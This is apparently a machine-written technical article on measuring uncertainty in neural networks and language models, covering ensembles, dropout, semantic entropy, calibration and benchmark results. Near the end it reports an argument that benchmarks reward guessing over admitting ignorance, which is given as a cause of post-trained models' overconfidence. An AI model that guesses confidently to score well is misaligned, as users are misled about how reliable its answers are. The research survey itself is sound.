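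Distance-aware methods try to keep such inputs apart. They often use residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so the output is $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If spectral normalisation keeps the correction from stretching distances by more than a factor $c$ below 1, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

$$(1 - c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1 + c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

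The lower bound holds because the inputs pass through unchanged, and the corrections can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the distance between two inputs. With $c = 0.5$, two inputs that are 50 apart stay at least 25 apart after one block. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after four blocks the minimum distance is only about 3.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts a Gaussian process on top of such features. Its variance grows as an input's features move away from those of the training data. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues, instead fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and treats a low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Both methods need only one large network, so they don't rely on disagreement between networks.

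Wizgall and colleagues' tests, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was known, support preserving distances. Their SNGP's epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true values, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but doesn't constrain them. The two methods also build their output layers differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Adding spectral normalisation to other networks gives better evidence. The change clearly improved how well they preserved local distances, while strong weight decay, an ordinary form of regularisation, had little effect. For Laplace methods, the benefit grew with depth because deep unconstrained networks preserved distances worst.

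Knowing the distance to the training data doesn't help with every kind of mistake. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiment, the networks were wrong in a region that contained training points. SNGP also did little better than guessing on the red wines that were no further from the training data than the white ones.

### Dropout and the amount of data

Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread of predictions under dropout need not shrink as data accumulate if the dropout rate stays fixed. A small linear model shows why. Suppose a network has to learn one quantity, whose average in the training data is $\bar y$, as the sum of $K$ equal weights $w$. Dropout removes each weight with probability $p$ and scales up the remaining ones so that the expected sum stays the same. The expected squared error is then

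$$\mathrm{Var}(y) + (\bar y - Kw)^2 + vKw^2, \qquad v = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last term is the variance that dropout adds to the prediction. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w = \bar y/(K + v)$, so the standard deviation across dropout passes is

$$\frac{\sqrt{vK}}{K + v}\;\bar y$$

The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula. With a dropout rate of 0.5, 100 weights and an average distance of 20 metres, the standard deviation is 1.98 metres, whether the network was trained on ten measurements or ten million. Using 400 weights cuts it to 1.00 metre without any new data. In this model, the spread depends on the designer's choices, whereas real uncertainty about an average would shrink with the square root of the number of measurements.

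One reply is that the dropout rate should also be fitted to the data, as in concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed in 2017. Its penalty discourages very low rates but has less effect as the dataset grows, so the rate can fall. In the example, a rate of 0.01 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.20 metres.

Another reply to Osband's objection is that a fixed dropout rate doesn't always have this effect. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) used a fixed rate of 0.5 on handwritten digits and found that mutual information fell as they added training data. This can happen in a classifier because softmax flattens large differences. If the gap between two logits varies from 8 to 12 across passes, every pass gives almost the same probabilities. Regression results are closer to Osband's prediction. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiment, dropout's variance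 fell only from 0.009 with 100 points to 0.008 with 500, while the reference variance fell by two thirds. Osband's objection therefore seems strongest for regression with a fixed rate.

### Larger networks agree more

Fellaji and Pennerath found that larger networks disagreed less, even though they can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks and, separately, networks with dropout, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for large networks with little training data, where it should have been highest.

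This affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath used the epistemic estimates of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to distinguish its test photographs from photographs of house numbers. For large networks trained on little data, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning that house numbers tended to get lower epistemic estimates than familiar images. The same happened for small networks trained on a lot of data, which they couldn't explain. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data.

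Lower disagreement in a larger network isn't necessarily an error. The larger networks were somewhat more accurate, so lower uncertainty may have been appropriate. More ways to set the weights also don't necessarily lead to more varied predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) analyses how redundant weights can leave uncertainty about a network's parameters that doesn't appear in its predictions. An AUC below 0.5 is harder to explain in these ways.

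Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. The earlier example can illustrate the effect of such averaging. There, networks give an input a probability of 0.95 with a 60% chance and 0.05 with a 40% chance, and the mutual information between single networks is 0.478. If the networks are grouped into ensembles of 12 and each group's average is treated as one member, the variance between members falls to a twelfth and the mutual information to about 0.03. The individual networks haven't changed, but averaging hides most of their disagreement inside the groups.

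Kirsch combined 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers shrank and their detection got modestly worse. He also repeated Fellaji and Pennerath's experiment with digits. Mutual information fell as the networks got wider while accuracy stayed about the same, but detection of clothing images improved slightly. Mutual information can therefore shrink a lot without losing the ranking of images that detection depends on.

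Kirsch looked for hidden members inside a wide network by searching for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well but differed from each other as much as possible. The subsets' mutual information was close to that of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis, but the search selects for differences between the subsets, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The subsets were also worse at detecting clothing images than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

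A simpler version for large image classifiers skips averaging features across the image and makes a separate prediction for each region. With ResNets, rejecting images by how much their regions' predictions disagreed gave better accuracy and NLL overall than rejecting them by the original network's entropy, but worse calibration. After temperature scaling, the advantage was mostly limited to the images with the lowest uncertainty.

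Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain the effect. He also mentions a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all starting weights lead to the same predictions. But extreme width alone doesn't guarantee agreement, because in the standard version of that theory, the random function a network computes before training still affects its predictions away from the data. Young's formula for linear models shows the same thing.

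Measurements on much larger networks show the spread between models' predictions declining gradually rather than collapsing. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of similar size that predict the next piece of a text. Some pairs differed only in their random seeds, and others also differed in training data or architecture. They define the spread as how much combining the models' predictions lowers the average NLL. This spread fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Halving it would take 32 times as many parameters at $\gamma = 0.20$ and almost 6,000 times as many at $\gamma = 0.08$.

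They then compared the spread with the regret that remains after combining the models, which includes the errors that the models share. The table shows how much each would fall if the number of parameters grew tenfold, calculated from their fitted exponents:

| Model family | Fall in spread | Fall in remaining regret |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen (dense models) | 24% | 47% |
| Small character-level models | 17% | 32% |

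The shared errors shrink faster than disagreement does, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of a single model's regret. The word "collapse" suggests the opposite. The result depends on an estimate of the lowest possible NLL for the text, since nobody knows the exact value. It is also an average over many texts, so models could still agree confidently on a wrong prediction for particular ones.

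It is well established that disagreement between models tends to fall as networks grow. So far, the clearest examples of serious failures come from simple image classifiers, often trained on little data. Implicit ensembling is a plausible but unproven explanation for these failures.

### When the data change after training

Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. Suppose a network's forecasts of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, until a new camera produces blurrier images and accuracy drops to 70%. If the network still forecasts 0.9, its NLL rises from 0.325 to 0.765. Temperature scaling on the old images wouldn't have helped, because the network was already calibrated on them. Finding the right temperature requires labelled images from the new camera.

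Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this on a large scale in 2019, using increasingly corrupted images as well as other kinds of data. NLL and calibration got worse for every method as corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images didn't guarantee it on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling fitted to clean data fell behind, while deep ensembles held up best in most of the comparisons. The study is a major reason for ensembles' good reputation.

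Wizgall and colleagues cite later, less encouraging results for some other methods and kinds of data. In work from 2022, methods that rely on a single network's features detected unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated when the data shifted. In a 2023 study, networks that predict numbers became very overconfident when the data changed.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that ensembles of graph neural networks, which work on data such as road networks, add little. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, the members still agreed, and the ensemble improved NLL by less than 3%. The paper links this agreement to smoothing, which limits how much the members' predictions can differ. A Gaussian process that reported much more uncertainty achieved a better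 NLL on traffic data, so more uncertainty would have been useful.

Disagreement can still vary with the subject. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested their language models on specialised material, including chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. The models disagreed more on this material than on ordinary web text, though larger models again disagreed less.

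## Do these measures work for language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so each step is a classification with a very large number of classes. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Its NLL is therefore a sum, which researchers usually divide by the number of tokens $T$:

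$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. This is a proper score for predicting text, and models learn to minimise it in pre-training, the long first phase of training on large collections of text. But the score depends on both the answer a text gives and how the text words it.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France always answers Paris, but varies the wording. It replies "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.2. If the reference answer is the full sentence, its total NLL is 1.609, although the model names Paris with a probability of 1. The entropy over the three replies is 1.030, and all of it comes from wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns that token-level uncertainty can mislead for this reason.

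Dividing by the number of tokens can also hide uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a reply has six tokens. The first five are predictable words with a probability of 0.99 each, and the last is the answer, with a probability of 0.05. The NLL per token is 0.508, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.60.

### Five right answers or five guesses

If someone asks a language model the same question ten times, it may give ten different answers. All ten come from the same weights and the same predictive distribution, so they count as one ensemble member rather than ten. With only one member, mutual information is zero however much the answers vary.

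A model asked to name any of the five Great Lakes might give each lake a probability of 0.2. When asked for the birth year of an obscure painter, it might also spread its guesses evenly over five years, one of which is correct.

| | Great Lakes | Painter |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Variation ratio, many samples | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is correct | 100% | 20% |
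| Regret | 0 | 1.609 |

The regret for the lakes assumes that the true distribution of answers is uniform. The samples vary equally in both cases, but the painter's birth year is the only answer the model doesn't know. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) describes the general case, in which a model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ equally valid answers and each has an NLL of $\log N$. A score based on that probability wrongly indicates that the model knows less when a question has more correct answers.

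*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no score computed from the predicted distribution alone can determine the regret. For any prediction over $K$ answers, the regret is zero if the prediction matches the true distribution. But the model's least likely answer has a probability of at most $1/K$, and if that answer is the only correct one, the regret is at least $\log K$. Any score computed from the prediction is the same in both cases.

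### Voting and semantic entropy

The simplest way to adapt the variation ratio to language models is to sample several answers and compute the share that differ from the most common one. This is the version that draws labels, so it measures total uncertainty. It works when the answers are short enough to match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

For free text, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy for this, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024. It takes three steps:

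1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares each new answer with the existing groups. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, and an answer that fits no group starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

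Writing $C_k$ for a group, the result is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p(C_k \mid x) \log p(C_k \mid x)$$

Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) gives the usual alternative, which replaces $p(C_k \mid x)$ with the share of samples in group $C_k$. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" once and "Rome" twice. Treating every distinct string as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.280. Grouping the strings by meaning gives eight samples for Paris and two for Rome, with an entropy of 0.500 and a variation ratio of 0.2.

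Entropy estimated by counting samples is too low on average. If five answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 1.609, but the average estimate from ten samples is about 1.38.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that semantic entropy is formally the aleatoric term, although it is often used to find answers that a model doesn't know. It is computed from a single setting of the model's billions of weights, and estimating the epistemic term would take several plausible settings.

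Tomov and colleagues explain why semantic entropy can still detect ignorance when a question has exactly one right answer. The true distribution then has zero entropy, so the regret equals the NLL of the right answer. A model that spreads its probability across several answers can't give the right one a high probability. With two possible answers and a model entropy of 0.500, for instance, neither answer has a probability above 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.223.

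Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a confident answer can be wrong. But a model with a low average NLL can't make many such mistakes. Suppose its average NLL is 0.3 and it gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions. Each confident error has an NLL of at least 2.996, so at most 10% of all questions can be confident errors, and at least 87% of the confident answers are right. Both arguments fail when a question has several right answers.

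### Feeding answers back into the prompt

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty directly. It samples an answer from the model, then repeats the question with that answer included in the prompt as a possibility. The added answer shouldn't change the model's probabilities much if epistemic uncertainty is low, but it may shift them toward that answer if epistemic uncertainty is high.

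Write $q(y_1, y_2)$ for the probability of getting $y_1$ first and $y_2$ after $y_1$ has been added to the prompt. The score is the mutual information between the two answers:

$$I = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y_1, y_2)\,\|\,q(y_1)\,q(y_2)\big)$$

If the true process answers a repeated question independently each time, its joint distribution is a product. No product is closer to $q$ than the product of $q$'s own marginals, so the divergence between the model's pairs and the true ones is at least the mutual information $I$. A high $I$ therefore shows that the model's distribution over pairs is wrong, though the distribution can also be wrong when $I$ is low.

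In the painter example, suppose that adding a year to the prompt raises that year's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves 0.05 for each of the other years. The mutual information is then 0.832. If adding a lake to the other prompt doesn't change the probabilities, its mutual information is zero, so the method separates the two questions.

Whether it does so in practice depends on how the model responds to the prompt. Mentioning Lake Erie might make a model name a different lake. If it never repeats Erie and gives each of the other four a probability of 0.25, the mutual information is 0.223, although the model has learned all five lakes. Johnson and colleagues' method avoids this problem by training the network on pairs of answers, so that it learns what one answer implies about another. Tomov and colleagues object that Yadkori's method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how language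 models respond to misleading context.

### Clarifying the question

Some answers vary because the question is unclear. "Who won the Wimbledon singles title in 2019?" could refer to the men's or the women's event. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the model fixed and varies the question. The method generates several clarifications, appends each to the question and collects the model's answers.

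Suppose the model gives Novak Djokovic 0.95 and Simona Halep 0.05 when "men's" is added, and the reverse when "women's" is added. The averaged prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693. The average entropy after clarification is 0.199. The difference, 0.495, is the mutual information between the clarification and the answer. Hou and colleagues use it to estimate the aleatoric uncertainty due to ambiguity.

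This reverses the roles of the two terms in an ordinary ensemble, where mutual information is the epistemic part, because the members here are different readings of the question instead of different models. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that treating the remaining entropy as epistemic departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on the ambiguity term. Their caution is justified, because a request to name one of the Great Lakes needs no clarification, so all 1.609 of its entropy would fall in the remaining term and be wrongly counted as epistemic.

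*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) turns the same idea into a test. It clarifies questions that had high uncertainty, samples ten new answers to each and measures uncertainty again. A large drop suggests that ambiguity caused the original uncertainty. The paper measures this for each model separately, because a question that human annotators call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model.

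### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues tested these methods on questions for which they could estimate a true distribution of answers. They started from two existing datasets and counted how often each valid answer appears with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they also used TriviaQA, a standard set of quiz questions with one right answer each.

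The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each before and after training to follow instructions. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the question with the higher regret, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the six models, except for mutual information, which comes from ensembles of the three model families.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
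|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Feeding answers back | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

When questions had several right answers, every method did much worse, including the one Yadkori and colleagues designed for such questions. Even mutual information from real ensembles failed. If five models are each certain of a different Great Lake, their mutual information is 1.609, the highest possible value, although their average prediction is exactly right. Mutual information doesn't equal the expected regret here because none of the models has the true probabilities.

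How bad this is depends on whether Wikipedia counts are the right target. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts give Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that always answers "Elsa" has infinite regret by this standard, but the person asking gets a correct answer every time. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions with other text collections, so the counts are fairly stable. They acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach such frequencies with unlimited data.

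Goloburda and colleagues used a target that is closer to what most users want, which is whether the answer is correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one with a single valid answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 scores on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4.1. For each score, they refused the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. In the table, 1 is a perfect order and 0 is a random one:

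| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value on questions with several valid answers, but it was still far better than chance. I think this result is the better guide for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues' results matter more for someone who needs the model's probabilities to be accurate.

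Unlike questions with several valid answers, which make a model look too uncertain, vague questions can make it look too confident. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. These figures may not apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because Goloburda and colleagues left them out.

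### Errors that every sample repeats

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Then all the samples fall into one group, and both the semantic entropy and the variation ratio are zero, their lowest possible value. No score based on disagreement can rank such an answer as more doubtful than a correct one. Ensembles have the same problem when their members share a bias.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy separates a model's errors from its correct answers, using trivia and science questions and four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing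 (0.5) or worse.

Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one sampled answer to the next, but about as many, or slightly more, self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. If this trend continues, measuring disagreement between answers will catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes.

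However, the count depends on how the samples are drawn. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and a right one 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples are wrong about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, this would happen only 3.5% of the time. Some of the self-consistent errors may therefore come from models that give the right answer a noticeable probability.

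A different model often doesn't repeat the error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained a small network to predict from that model's internal state whether the answer was wrong. Combining this detector with one of the same kind trained on the original model raised the AUC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

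### Calibration before and after post-training

Disagreement between a model's sampled answers can give a usable confidence score if that score is calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group of equivalent answers, which is one minus the variation ratio.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have only been through pre-training, are usually well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, even though nobody trained them to be. Their explanation is based on NLL. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. If we treat each case as a choice between the top answer and everything else, lowering the confidence to 60% would cut the expected NLL from 0.696 to 0.673. Training to minimize NLL should find such an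 easy improvement.

To make that correction, the model has to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a particular answer. This is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, so the theory predicts that such answers need not be calibrated. In tests on four datasets, with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only short answers from base models were reliably calibrated. The full theory is still a conjecture because some of its steps have been proved only in weaker versions.

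Most people use models after post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The "after" figures use the chat format in which people normally use the models:

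| Model | Accuracy before / after | ECE before / after | Brier score before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% / 69% | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% / 79% | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% / 73% | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% / 83% | 0.04 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% / 58% | 0.06 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% / 74% | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.14 / 0.24 |

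All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. Their Brier scores also got worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. Gemma 3 4B's figures are close to those of a model completely certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. Post-training itself caused most of the decline, and the chat format added a little.

One likely cause is how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on these benchmarks by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

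Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points when they measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", and 27 points when the models chose from phrases such as "very high". Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

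### Newer models and exact probabilities

The newest test scores the probabilities that models state against known true ones. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds with written rules, in which a paper is accepted or rejected, a company defaults or doesn't, and an AI system leaks a secret or doesn't. The models read a short memo that leaves out some of what determines the outcome. Dai and colleagues know the rules and the chance of each hidden detail, so they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo and report regret for every case without repeated labels.

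The test covered 16 models, each given 25 example memos and their outcomes in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average regret on paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. Half of the 16 were decision models, which return a probability instead of writing text. The decision models offered most of the best combinations of price and accuracy.

More examples didn't always help. On paper reviews, going from no examples to 50 lowered the regret of Jev, one of the decision models, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised the regret of GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes text, from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than a forecaster who ignored every memo and always predicted 24.1%, the share of papers accepted in this world. That forecaster's regret would be 0.358, which can be calculated from the published entropies.

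Luna's results varied considerably between tasks and between random samples of cases, and its regret on credit risk fell with more examples. The memos come from fixed templates and follow invented rules, so the test partly measures how well a model learns a new rule from a few cases. A model that gives good probabilities on these memos may not do so on real papers or companies.
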